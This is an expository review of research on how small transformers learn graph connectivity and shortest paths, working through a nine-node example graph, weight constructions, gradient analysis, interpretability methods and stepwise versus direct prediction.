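# How small transformers learn graph connectivity and shortest paths

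## The tasks, the graphs and the models

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether one point of a network can reach another by following its links. Path-finding also asks for a route, and the shortest-path problem asks for the shortest one. Fast, exact algorithms for all of these problems have existed for decades. Researchers train small transformers (the type of neural network on which large language models run) on them to study how the trained models reach their answers. This is practical because a program can generate unlimited training examples, every answer is clearly right or wrong, and a model with a few layers is small enough to inspect in detail. The task also has some bearing on reasoning because, as Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, if each link stands for an "if … then" sentence, finding a path amounts to finding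 a proof in a very simple logic.

### Graphs and their matrices

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Edges can be followed in both directions in an undirected graph, but in only one direction in a directed graph. A path is a sequence of nodes joined by edges. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a directed graph in which no path returns to its starting node. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes.

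The running example is a DAG with nine nodes and two branches:

A→B→C→D→E

A→F→G→H→I

The start is A and the goal is E. Two matrices describe the graph. The adjacency matrix, *A* (italic to distinguish it from node A), has a 1 in row i, column k wherever an edge runs from i to k. The reachability matrix, *R*, has a 1 in row t, column k wherever node k can reach node t, and every node counts as reaching itself. Rows therefore stand for starting nodes in *A* but destinations in *R*.

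| Node | Its row in *A* (columns A to I) | Its row in *R* (columns A to I) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| B | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| C | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| D | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| E | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| F | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| G | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
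| H | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| I | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

*R* can be computed by multiplying *A* by itself. Entry (i, k) of *A*² counts the routes of exactly two edges from i to k, entry (i, k) of *A*³ counts those of three edges, and so on. If every diagonal entry of *A* is first set to 1, so that a route can stay at a node for a step, entry (i, k) of the m-th power is positive whenever k is within m edges of i. For nine nodes, the eighth power is always enough to find *R*.

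In the undirected version of the example, the two branches form a single chain of nine nodes, from E through A to I. Every node can reach every other, and the diameter rises from 4 to 8.

### Why the first step is the hard one

From B onwards, each node has a single outgoing edge, so the route to E is fixed. A has edges to both B and F, and nothing in its neighbourhood shows which one leads to E. Only row E of *R* shows this, with a 1 under B and a 0 under F. A model without *R* has to work out the equivalent by searching.

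Saparov and colleagues measure the amount of searching by what they call lookahead. This is either the length of the path from start to goal or the length of the longest path that leaves the start and shares no other node with that path, whichever is smaller. They use the smaller length because a search can end either by finding the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end. In the example both branches have four edges, so the lookahead is 4. Without G, H and I, it would be 1, because the wrong branch would end at F. The difficulty also depends on the direction of the search. A search backward from E involves no choices, because every node has exactly one incoming edge.

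### What a transformer does with a sequence

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which here are mostly node names. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes the running example as the tokens A E A B C D E, which give the start, the goal and then the path, followed by an end-of-line marker. The model looks up each token in a learned table to get its embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. Another vector usually gives the token's position.

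From there, each position in the sequence has one vector that passes through all L layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so earlier information remains unless a later layer cancels it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It then scores the query at one position against the keys at the visible positions, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. The weighted average is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V, where dₖ is the length of a query. A layer can run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results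 to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. A model with L layers therefore has L rounds of exchange between positions before it answers, which is why depth matters so much for search.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per possible token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model is trained to predict the next token. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. A model can predict most steps correctly and still often miss the goal. In the running example, a model that has learned every edge but doesn't use the goal picks the first of the four steps at random from two options and gets the other three right with certainty. Its loss on the first step is log 2, about 0.69. Its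 average accuracy per step is 87.5 per cent, but half of the paths that should end at E end at I.

Most language models apply a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. Saparov and colleagues omit the mask because their edges come in random order, so processing an edge may require information from one later in the list.

### Graph in the weights, graph in the prompt

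Wang and colleagues train on paths from one fixed graph. At test time the model is given only a start and a goal, so it must have memorised any information it uses about the edges. The alternative is to list the edges of a new graph in every prompt. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) does this for shortest paths, and Saparov and colleagues do it for DAGs.

Memorising a graph in the weights and searching one given in the prompt are different problems, even when the graph is the same. With the graph in the weights, the name E means the same node in every example, so training can attach facts to it, such as that B, C and D lead to E and nothing leads out. With the graph in the prompt, both Cohen and colleagues and Saparov and colleagues shuffle the node names between examples. A fact about E from one example can be false in another, so the weights have to hold a procedure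 instead. The bottlenecks also differ. To memorise a graph of n nodes, a model must fit something like an n-by-n table into vectors of width d. To search a new graph, it must pass information from edge to edge within L layers. If a memorising model fails to join two training paths end to end, a model with every edge in its prompt may not fail in the same way, and its success would not refute the first result.

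Some designs fall between memorising a single graph and reading a new one from a list of edges in each prompt. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses a single memorised DAG, but in a second set of experiments the model memorises many small DAGs and the prompt includes sample paths that show which of them connect. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a new graph each time, but the input is an adjacency matrix with one row per node. The model therefore never has to learn that two neighbouring tokens form an edge, which takes up part of the network when edges are given as text.

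The tasks differ just as much in what the model must output. In direct prediction the model answers immediately, while in stepwise prediction it first writes out the intermediate nodes. Khona and colleagues train separate models for the two. On the running example, the direct model reads goal E and start A and must emit a token for "path" or "no path", while the stepwise model writes A B C D E before it answers. Writing out the nodes helps because the model runs all its layers again for each new token and can read what it has already written. But this doesn't help it choose between B and F, a choice it must still make in a single run. Saparov and colleagues isolate that choice by having their model output only the next node on the way to the goal.

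In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) have the model write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up, and tries another, so the model can recover from a wrong first step. Under their rules, A F G H I H G F A B C D E is a correct answer to the example, whereas in the format of Wang and colleagues, moving from A to F first leads to failure.

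Scores are hard to compare across studies because the tasks and scoring rules differ. Ye and colleagues ask about all pairs of nodes at once and count a graph as solved only if every entry is right. Saparov and colleagues accept any next node that lies on some path to the goal. Cohen and colleagues add up the probabilities the model gives to all the shortest paths.

### How the graphs come about

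The usual method for generating a random graph, due to Erdős and Rényi, fixes the number of nodes and includes each possible edge independently with the same probability p. Ye and colleagues use it with 20 nodes and p = 0.08 in their first experiment, so a node has about one and a half neighbours on average. The method produces a DAG if the nodes are put in order and edges may only go from earlier nodes to later ones. Khona and colleagues generate their DAGs this way, with a fixed p. Saparov and colleagues change this method to keep the graphs sparse. Each node draws one parent from the earlier nodes with probability 5/8, and two, three or four parents with probability 1/8 each.

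Most such graphs are easy because they require little lookahead. When Saparov and colleagues drew 10 million of them with 41 nodes, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and larger values became exponentially rarer. They called anything above 6 "astronomically unlikely". A model could do well on this distribution after seeing hardly any problems like the running example, so Saparov and colleagues also built a "balanced" distribution in which every lookahead is equally common.

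A layered DAG gives more control over path length. Its nodes are arranged in layers, and edges run only from one layer to the next, again each with probability p. Every path between two given layers has the same number of edges, so Khona and colleagues can cap the length of training paths and test on longer ones. The running example is a layered DAG, with A alone in the first layer, B and F in the second, and so on to E and I.

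When undirected graphs are small enough, researchers can list them all instead of sampling at random. Cohen and colleagues list every connected graph with 3 to 10 nodes, about 12 million non-isomorphic graphs, and hold out a fifth for testing.

### Looking inside

When the graph is in the weights, the most direct check is to compare the weights with *A* and *R*. Wang and colleagues multiply together the parts of a one-layer model that turn the current node into scores for the next node. This gives a table with one row and one column per node, and they check whether its large entries are in the same positions as the ones in *A*. They compare a second table, for the goal, with *R* in the same way. A match is good evidence that training stored the graph. In a simple network the two tables add up to the model's output, so a match is also fair evidence of how the model uses the graph. This second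 inference is weaker with more layers, because later layers can change what earlier layers contribute or leave it unused. The method doesn't work when the graph changes with every prompt, because there is no fixed graph to compare the weights with.

Probing trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a known fact from a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a particular input. For example, a probe might predict from the vector at B whether B can reach E. Cohen and colleagues use a similar method without a classifier, correlating distances between internal vectors with distances defined by graph theory. Success shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may even compute the fact itself from raw edge information, so it is useful to compare the results with those from an untrained network.

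To find out what information the model uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation. Activation patching does this by replacing part of the internal state and measuring how the output changes. Researchers can run the example once with goal E and once with goal I, then repeat the first run with the vector at one position and layer replaced by the one from the second run. If the answer flips from B to F, that vector carried the goal to the rest of the network. Saparov and colleagues reconstruct whole chains of such dependencies. They set single attention weights to zero or to the largest value in their row and keep the weights for which this noticeably lowers the score of the model's answer. They then swap node names in the input to find out which names each remaining step relies on. They apply this method to 2,000 inputs and, as a control, to a randomly initialised model, in which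 it does not find the algorithm.

This is the strongest available evidence about mechanism, but it covers only the inputs tested and depends on the thresholds chosen. A transplanted vector can push the network into a state that no real input produces, and if a patch has no effect, the same information may simply be travelling by another route. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also use algorithms or heuristics other than the one they identify.

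Several of the studies also prove theorems. A proof that suitable weights exist shows only what a transformer could do, not whether gradient descent would find those weights. The proofs about training apply to simplified models. Ma and Sojoudi, for instance, fix the first of their two layers by hand and train only part of the second.

| Study | Setting | Graphs | Model | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
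| Wang and colleagues | In the weights | One directed graph, 100–500 nodes | 1–6 layers, 1–6 heads, width 120 | A full path |
| Khona and colleagues | In the weights; partly in the prompt in a second set of experiments | Random and layered DAGs | 2 layers; 1 layer for the analysis | "Path" or "no path", direct or stepwise; a full path in the second set |
| Saparov and colleagues | In the prompt | DAGs of up to 41 nodes | 6 layers, 1 head, width 16 in the main experiments | The next node |
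| Cohen and colleagues | In the prompt | Connected undirected graphs, 3–10 nodes | 2 layers, 1–8 heads, width 512 | A shortest path, node by node |
| Ye and colleagues | In the prompt, as a matrix | Undirected random graphs, 8–64 nodes | Mostly 1–3 layers | Connected or not, for all pairs at once |
| Ma and Sojoudi | In the prompt | Directed graphs, cycles allowed, 16 nodes in the main experiment | 2 layers, the first fixed | Every move of a depth-first search |

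## How a model stores one graph in its weights

To find out what a model must store when the graph is in its weights, Wang and colleagues begin with an algorithm written by hand:

1. Begin a path at the start node.
2. Find every node k that is a neighbour of the current node i and can reach the goal j. In matrix terms, *A*(i,k) = 1 and *R*(j,k) = 1.
3. Pick one of these nodes at random, add it to the path and make it the current node.
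4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the current node is the goal.

If the start can reach the goal, so can every node the algorithm picks, so the algorithm never has to backtrack. In the running example, with start A and goal E, B is the only neighbour of A with a 1 in row E of *R*, so the algorithm moves to B.

The choice of next node depends only on the current node and the goal, not on the nodes already visited, so a very shallow model can be enough.

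### A transformer that runs the algorithm

Wang and colleagues prove that for any graph of n nodes, and any error rate ε above zero, there is a transformer with one layer, one head and a width of n + 2 that picks a correct next node with probability at least 1 − ε. They prove this by constructing the weights explicitly. The model uses one coordinate for each node, one for the end-of-line marker, and one to flag the second position in the sequence, which always holds the goal.

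In the attention step, which comes first, only the flagged position has a non-zero key. If its score is s and all other scores are 0, its attention weight in a sequence of N tokens is eˢ/(eˢ + N − 1). This approaches 1 as s grows, so when s is large, every position attends almost entirely to the goal. The value matrix contains *R* multiplied by a large constant c, so attention adds c times row j of *R* to the vector at the current position. That vector already has a 1 in the current node's coordinate and a 0 in every other node's coordinate (a "one-hot" vector).

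The feed-forward part now has to recover the current node from this mixture. Because the current node can reach the goal, its coordinate is c + 1, while no other coordinate exceeds c. Subtracting c everywhere and setting negative results to zero leaves a single 1, at the current node. The second feed-forward matrix contains c times *A*, and multiplying by it turns that 1 into c times row i of *A*. The final score of each node k is

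c·*R*(j,k) + c·*A*(i,k), plus 1 if k is the current node.

With c = 10, current node A and goal E, node B scores 20, A scores 11, and C, D, E and F score 10 each. G, H and I score 0. Softmax gives B a probability of about 99.97 per cent, and a larger c brings it closer to 1. A sum can replace a logical "and" here because the model only has to find the highest score.

The construction works only while the current node can reach the goal. If the model were at F with goal E, the subtraction would leave nothing, and the model would choose among A, B, C, D and E regardless of the edges out of F. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having attention write row j of *R* into coordinates separate from the current node's, so that the feed-forward part can read the current node directly. This version has a width of 4n + 8 and explicit bounds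 on how large the attention scores must be. Apart from the constant c, a node scores 2 if it is a neighbour of the current node and can reach the goal, 1 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise.

### What gradient descent stores

Whoever writes these weights by hand already knows *R*. A model in training sees only paths. To work out what gradient descent can extract from them, Wang and colleagues analyse a simpler model with one layer and one head. The simplifications are substantial:

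- Attention always puts its full weight on the goal. The model does not learn where to attend.
- There is no layer normalisation, the step in which a real transformer rescales each vector before attention and before the feed-forward part.
- The feed-forward part is linear. It multiplies the current node's vector by a single matrix, Wᴹ, and does not see what attention has retrieved.
- The token vectors are one-hot and carry no position information, and the model reads its scores directly from the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs.

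Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix selects one row of the matrix. The feed-forward part therefore contributes row i of Wᴹ, for the current node, and attention contributes row j of the value matrix Wⱽ, for the goal. The model's prediction is

P(k | i, j) = softmax(Wᴹ[i] + Wⱽ[j]) at k = exp(Wᴹ(i,k) + Wⱽ(j,k)) / Σₗ exp(Wᴹ(i,l) + Wⱽ(j,l)).

Both matrices start as tables of arbitrary numbers. Their only built-in difference is that the current node selects the row in one and the goal selects it in the other.

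Let N(i,j,k) be the number of steps in the training data at which the current node is i, the goal is j and the next token is k, and let N(i,j) be the sum of these counts over k. Since the model's prediction depends only on i and j, the loss over all training paths is

ℓ = −Σ N(i,j,k) log P(k | i, j),

and writing out the logarithm gives

ℓ = −Σ N(i,j,k) [Wᴹ(i,k) + Wⱽ(j,k)] + Σ N(i,j) log Σₗ exp(Wᴹ(i,l) + Wⱽ(j,l)).

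The derivative of the last logarithm with respect to either weight for k is P(k | i, j). The gradients are therefore

∂ℓ/∂Wᴹ(i,k) = Σⱼ N(i,j) P(k | i, j) − Σⱼ N(i,j,k)

∂ℓ/∂Wⱽ(j,k) = Σᵢ N(i,j) P(k | i, j) − Σᵢ N(i,j,k).

Each gradient is the number of times the model expects k minus the number of times k actually comes next. Gradient descent moves a weight in the opposite direction to its gradient, so an entry rises when the model expects k too seldom and falls when it expects k too often. For an entry of Wᴹ there are three cases:

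- Node i is never the current node in training. Both sums are zero, and Wᴹ(i,k) keeps its initial value.
- Node i is sometimes the current node, but k never follows it. The second sum is zero and the first is positive, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. The weight falls at every update.
- Node k follows i at least once. If the weight becomes very low, the expected count approaches zero, the actual count outweighs it, and the weight rises again.

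Entries for edges that appear in training therefore stay high while the other entries in the same row keep decreasing, so Wᴹ comes to resemble the adjacency matrix of the observed edges.

The same three cases apply to Wⱽ, with the goal in place of the current node. Training keeps Wⱽ(j,k) high only if k appears after the start node on a training path that ends at j, a relation called observed reachability. The start node does not count because the prompt supplies it, so the model never has to choose it as a next step. The gradient does not raise an entry just because k leads to a third node that leads to j.

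The theorem establishes only the direction of the updates, and for an observed pair it does so only when the weight is very low. It therefore does not show how far apart observed and unobserved entries end up, or how well a model with finite training separates them, both of which have to be measured in experiments.

The restriction to observed pairs comes from the training objective as much as from the network. The loss is lowest when P(k | i, j) matches the training frequency N(i,j,k)/N(i,j), and Wang and colleagues point out that a model would have a higher loss if it departed from those frequencies to include a reachability fact it had deduced. A later paper, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), describes the solutions that supervised training may introduce as spurious and "co-occurrence-based", which fits Wⱽ well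 because it records which nodes appear on paths to which goals. With a different objective, the model can go beyond the observed pairs. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) keeps nearly the same simplified model but also trains it to predict the node after next, and the extra loss can raise entries of Wⱽ for pairs whose reachability was not observed in training.

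### Both tables for the running example

Suppose the training data contains every path of one or two edges in the running example. There are 14 such paths, eight with one edge and six with two. In the table below, 1 marks an entry that training keeps high and 0 marks an entry that it lowers. Row A of Wⱽ has dashes because no training path ends at A, so its entries never change.

| Node | Its row in Wᴹ (columns A to I) | Its row in Wⱽ (columns A to I) |
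|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | – – – – – – – – – |
| B | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| C | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| D | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| E | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| F | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| G | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| H | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| I | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |

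Wᴹ matches *A* completely. Wⱽ has 14 ones where *R* has 29.

The first update shows the difference. If all weights start at zero, each of the ten tokens (nine nodes and the end-of-line marker) has a probability of 0.1. Node A is the current node at four training steps, and B follows it twice. The gradient for Wᴹ(A,B) is therefore 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and the weight rises. C never follows A, so the gradient for Wᴹ(A,C) is 0.4 and the weight falls.

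Two training paths have E as their goal: D→E and C→D→E. Together they contain five predictions, including the two end-of-line markers, so the expected count of any token is 0.5. D comes next once and E twice, so their gradients are −0.5 and −1.5, and their entries in row E of Wⱽ rise. B never comes next, so its gradient is +0.5, the same as F's, even though only B can reach E.

With start A and goal C, the trained model chooses correctly at the fork. Row A of Wᴹ has a 1 under B and F, and row C of Wⱽ has a 1 under B and C. B therefore scores 2, while F, C and the end-of-line marker score 1 each (the table has no column for the marker) and everything else scores 0. The model moves to B, where C scores 2 in the same way, and then to C. At C, the end-of-line marker scores 2 because it has followed C as the current node and has appeared on paths with goal C, so the model stops.

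This path was in the training data, so memorising it whole would have worked equally well. The tables also allow some generalisation. If training included one more path, A B C D E, row E of Wⱽ would gain a 1 under B and C. C would then score 2 at the first step from B to E, so the model could complete that route even though no training path starts at B and ends at E.

Without that extra path, no node scores 2 for start A and goal E. Feng and colleagues prove that if their constructed model stores observed reachability instead of *R*, it then almost always outputs either a neighbour of the current node or a node observed to reach the goal, which here means B, F, D or E.

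### Reading the tables out of trained models

Wang and colleagues first test the prediction on the simplified model, using one graph of ten nodes and three training sets. One set contains only the paths of a single edge, another adds 20 per cent of the longer paths, and the last contains every path. All three cover every edge, so the theory predicts the same Wᴹ each time but a different Wⱽ. The trained weights matched this prediction. Wᴹ showed the structure of the adjacency matrix in all three runs, while Wⱽ showed the reachability pairs in its own training set and no others. With single-edge paths, for example, the only node after the start is the goal, so observed reachability contains only each goal paired with itself. The graph was the same throughout, so the differences in Wⱽ must come from the choice of paths.

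Real transformers learn their own attention and have a nonlinear feed-forward part, so they might not end up in a similar state. To check, Wang and colleagues average the attention weights over the test set for one-layer, one-head models of width 120. Almost all the weight falls on the second token, the goal, most clearly in the accurate models trained on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes. The assumption of fixed attention therefore describes trained models fairly well, though the proof doesn't explain how training produces this pattern.

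*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) proves that missing part for a related task. It shows that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to attend to the right token, with a weight close to 1, and to store the walk's transition matrix in its value matrix. But a random walk has no goal, so the right token is the most recent one. The value matrix also holds one-step moves, which in the path-finding model belong in the feed-forward part. The result makes it more plausible that a path-finding model can learn where to attend, but doesn't prove it.

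Extracting the two tables takes more care, because a real model has no single matrix called Wᴹ. Let x be the embedding of the current node and y the embedding of the goal. If attention falls entirely on the goal, and layer normalisation is left aside, the scores for the next token are

[FFN(yWⱽ + x) + yWⱽ + x]Wₒ,

where FFN is the feed-forward part and Wₒ is the matrix that converts a vector into token scores. The terms xWₒ and yWⱽWₒ belong to the current node and the goal respectively. The difficulty is FFN(yWⱽ + x), which mixes the two. Wang and colleagues approximate it by FFN(yWⱽ) + FFN(x). They then collect everything that depends on the current node into one table, Wᴹ′, and everything that depends on the goal into another, Wⱽ′:

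row for the current node in Wᴹ′ = [FFN(x) + x]Wₒ

row for the goal in Wⱽ′ = [yWⱽ + FFN(yWⱽ)]Wₒ.

A check of the approximation compares the exact and split feed-forward outputs over all pairs of nodes. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, is 0.926 for the 100-node graph and between 0.87 and 0.93 for all five graph sizes up to 500 nodes. That is close enough to make the tables informative. However, errors for particular pairs can be larger than the average suggests, and the check does not show that the discarded interaction is unimportant at steps where two candidates have similar scores.

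In the part of Wᴹ′ that Wang and colleagues display for the 100-node graph, the large entries are exactly the ones that correspond to edges. The match is less exact when the graph has more nodes than the model has dimensions, because a product of matrices of rank 120 cannot reproduce every possible matrix with several hundred rows. Almost all edges still have large entries. The gap between the average weights of edges and non-edges widens during training until the model converges, as expected from the gradient argument.

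Wang and colleagues sort the entries of Wⱽ′ for the 100- and 200-node graphs into pairs observed in training, pairs that are reachable but unobserved, and unreachable pairs. Observed pairs have clearly higher average weights than the other two groups, whose averages are almost the same. If the model had deduced even part of the missing reachability and stored it in Wⱽ′, the average for reachable but unobserved pairs should have been higher. The same boundary appears in the models' accuracy, which drops when the start and goal are too far beyond observed reachability.

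Wang and colleagues also test a less artificial graph, based on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of coloured blocks. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, and each is a node. A solution to the original puzzle is a list of actions, but here the model writes the sequence of arrangements. Training uses 80 per cent of all start and goal pairs and 50,000 sequences. Models of width 30, 60 and 120 all reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the remaining pairs, though the narrower ones take longer. Since 30 and 60 are both less than 73, a width of about n is evidently sufficient but not always necessary.

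The weights again follow the training data where the data and the graph differ. Any arrangement can lead to any other, so every entry of *R* is 1. But the training paths never visit a node twice, and 24 nodes never appear on the way to any other goal. These are presumably the 24 ways of stacking all four blocks in one tower. A tower allows only one move, so a path that enters one can't leave without going back. The columns for these 24 nodes in Wⱽ′ are visibly lower than the rest. However, Blocksworld is an easy test because every test pair lies within observed reachability or one edge beyond it, so high accuracy here doesn't show whether the model can join separate paths.

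### Checking a step already taken

The two tables let a model choose its next node, but they give it no way to detect that its last step was invalid. In the simplified model, the previous node has no influence. Feng and colleagues train one-layer models to detect invalid steps by adding sequences that follow a valid path, take one step along an edge that does not exist, and end with an "abort" token. Only the abort token counts towards the loss on these sequences, so the model doesn't learn to produce the invalid step.

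Adding scores is not enough for this. Suppose a model gave each previous node a score f and each current node a score g, and compared their sum with a threshold. In the running example, A→B and F→G are edges, while A→G and F→B are not. The scores of the two edges add up to f(A) + g(B) + f(F) + g(G), and so do the scores of the two non-edges, so no threshold can separate the edges from the non-edges. Feng and colleagues' construction instead uses a second attention head, which retrieves the previous node's row of *A*, and one feed-forward unit per node. A unit is active only if its node is the current one and has a 1 in the retrieved row.

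The trained models depend on the same information. In models of width 384 on 300-node graphs, the abort token had an average probability of 0.987 after an invalid step to a node that could still reach the goal. That probability fell to 0.008 when Feng and colleagues removed all attention to the previous node, and to 0.001 when they replaced the previous node with one that made the path valid. Removing the feed-forward output eliminated the abort response completely. The linear feed-forward layer in the earlier proof is therefore a reasonable model of how a transformer chooses a next node, but it omits the ability to abort after an invalid step, which even a one-layer transformer can learn when the training data require it.

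This check needs only the edges, so gaps in observed reachability do not affect it. Feng and colleagues use it to restart failed attempts from the original prompt, up to 100 attempts in all. On graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, the width-384 models with the abort token returned valid paths in 98.9 to 99.7 per cent of cases, compared with 95.0 to 98.3 per cent for those without it. Both kinds of model could retry when a path ended at the wrong node. The models with the abort token needed at most 1.09 attempts on average.

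## Why writing out intermediate nodes helps when training paths are short

A model that has stored every edge of a graph still has to combine edges to answer a question about two distant nodes. It can do this one edge at a time by writing out the intermediate nodes, but whether this helps depends largely on which nodes appear together in the training data.

### Learning from overlapping pieces

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied this question with probabilities instead of paths. They generated Bayes nets, which are DAGs whose nodes are random variables. Each net had 100 binary variables, whose probabilities depended on their parents' values, and 100 randomly placed edges. They trained a transformer with 10 layers and a width of 512 on samples from a single net, so the graph was stored in its weights. Each sample listed some variables and their values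 in random order.

The samples were local. Each one covered a central variable and its neighbours up to some distance, usually a short one, and left out each of these variables with a probability of 20 per cent. Prystawski and colleagues also picked 25 pairs of variables in each net that were strongly related but not adjacent, and never showed both members of a pair in the same sample. They then tested whether the model could estimate the probability of one member given the value of the other. They obtained this estimate from the same trained model in four ways:

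- In direct prediction, the model reads the known variable and immediately gives a probability for the target.
- In scaffolded generation, it first generates values for intermediate variables that the researchers have chosen. On a chain, these are all the variables between the two.
- In free generation, it chooses the intermediate variables itself and continues until it names the target.
- In negative scaffolded generation, a control, it generates values for the same number of irrelevant variables.

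The methods that generate intermediate variables average over ten runs because each generated value adds randomness. With only one or two runs, scaffolded and free generation were less accurate than direct prediction.

Prystawski and colleagues prove for a simple chain that intermediate steps reduce the systematic error. Suppose the upper branch of the running example, A→B→C→D→E, is a chain of variables in which each variable copies its parent with probability 0.9. If A is 1, C is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The training data contain only neighbouring pairs, and the loss includes an extra term that pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities. For neighbours, the best estimate is a weighted average of the true value and 0.5. If the true value has a weight of three-quarters, the estimate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. A and C never appear together, so only the extra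 term affects their direct estimate, which is 0.5. Chaining the two neighbour estimates gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is closer to the true value of 0.82.

In general, the chained estimate gives the true probability some weight λ between 0 and 1, and its squared error is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. In this example λ is the product of the weights for the individual links, so the advantage shrinks with distance. From A to E the true probability is about 0.70, but the chained estimate is 0.56. The proof applies to an ideal minimiser of the loss, not to a transformer. Trained transformers tend to predict the target's overall frequency when they lack information about a pair, and the theory does not explain why.

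In the experiments with local data, scaffolded and free generation were both clearly more accurate than direct prediction, while generating irrelevant intermediate variables gave no such benefit. Direct prediction was almost perfect for strongly related pairs that had appeared together in training, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, even though in 30 per cent of cases its intermediate variables left at least one route of influence open between the known variable and the target.

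Two controls show that the kind of locality matters. In one, Prystawski and colleagues sampled the values from one net but chose the neighbourhoods from another. Variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, so the model learned no reliable steps it could chain. In the other control, each sample contained nearly all the variables, but never both members of a test pair. Direct prediction and free generation improved slowly and at about the same rate. So even when a pair never appears together in training, intermediate steps help only if the model has learned the individual steps well, which is probably harder when strong dependencies are scattered among a hundred variables.

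Local data also required less training. When Prystawski and colleagues put the test pairs back into the full samples, direct prediction needed about 650 million training tokens to match free generation trained on about 200 million tokens of local data.

### Direct and stepwise models on one graph

Khona and colleagues looked for the same advantage in path-finding. They used two kinds of 200-node graphs, random DAGs (which they call Bernoulli) and layered DAGs (which they call hierarchical), the latter with ten layers of 20 nodes. Both have an edge probability of 0.05, but nodes in the random DAG have about five outgoing edges on average, and there are many short routes. Nodes in the layered DAG average only about one outgoing edge, or somewhat more after unconnected graphs are discarded, and every path from the first layer to the last has nine edges.

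The training data always included each edge as a path of its own, so that the model could learn the whole graph. In the basic experiment, Khona and colleagues added all the paths between 20 per cent of the connected pairs, and an equal number of unconnected pairs. They then tested whether the two-layer models, of width 64, could tell if a path existed between pairs left out of training. The stepwise model was more accurate than the direct model on both kinds of graph, and the gap was larger on the layered DAG. The gap persisted when they replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training tokens with random ones. It shrank in layered DAGs with more edges, probably because more edges make short routes more likely.

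To test the role of path length, Khona and colleagues trained only on pairs fewer than Δ layers apart and tested on pairs at least Δ layers apart. The gap between the stepwise and direct models grew as Δ shrank. They suggest that a model trained on shorter paths must join more of them to reach a distant goal, which is easier one step at a time.

In the running example, Δ = 3 leaves the 14 training paths of one or two edges from the two earlier tables. The connected pairs left for testing are A–D, A–E, B–E, A–H, A–I and F–I. The direct model has never seen any of these pairs. For B–E and F–I, the stepwise model only needs to know the edges. For the other four, it must first choose between B and F, and the training paths don't determine which is correct. For example, no training path to E has B after the start node.

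The same is true of any layered DAG split in this way. The first node the model must choose is at least Δ − 1 layers from the goal, but the nodes that follow the start on training paths to that goal are at most Δ − 2 layers from it. Every test pair therefore requires a step beyond observed reachability. Khona and colleagues also show a model writing a path that combines pieces of several training paths, which conflicts with the failure to join such pieces in *ALPINE*. However, Khona and colleagues' accuracy figures count only the final "path" or "no path", and some routes involve few real choices. The widening gap is good evidence that intermediate nodes help, but weaker evidence that the model can plan across separate training paths.

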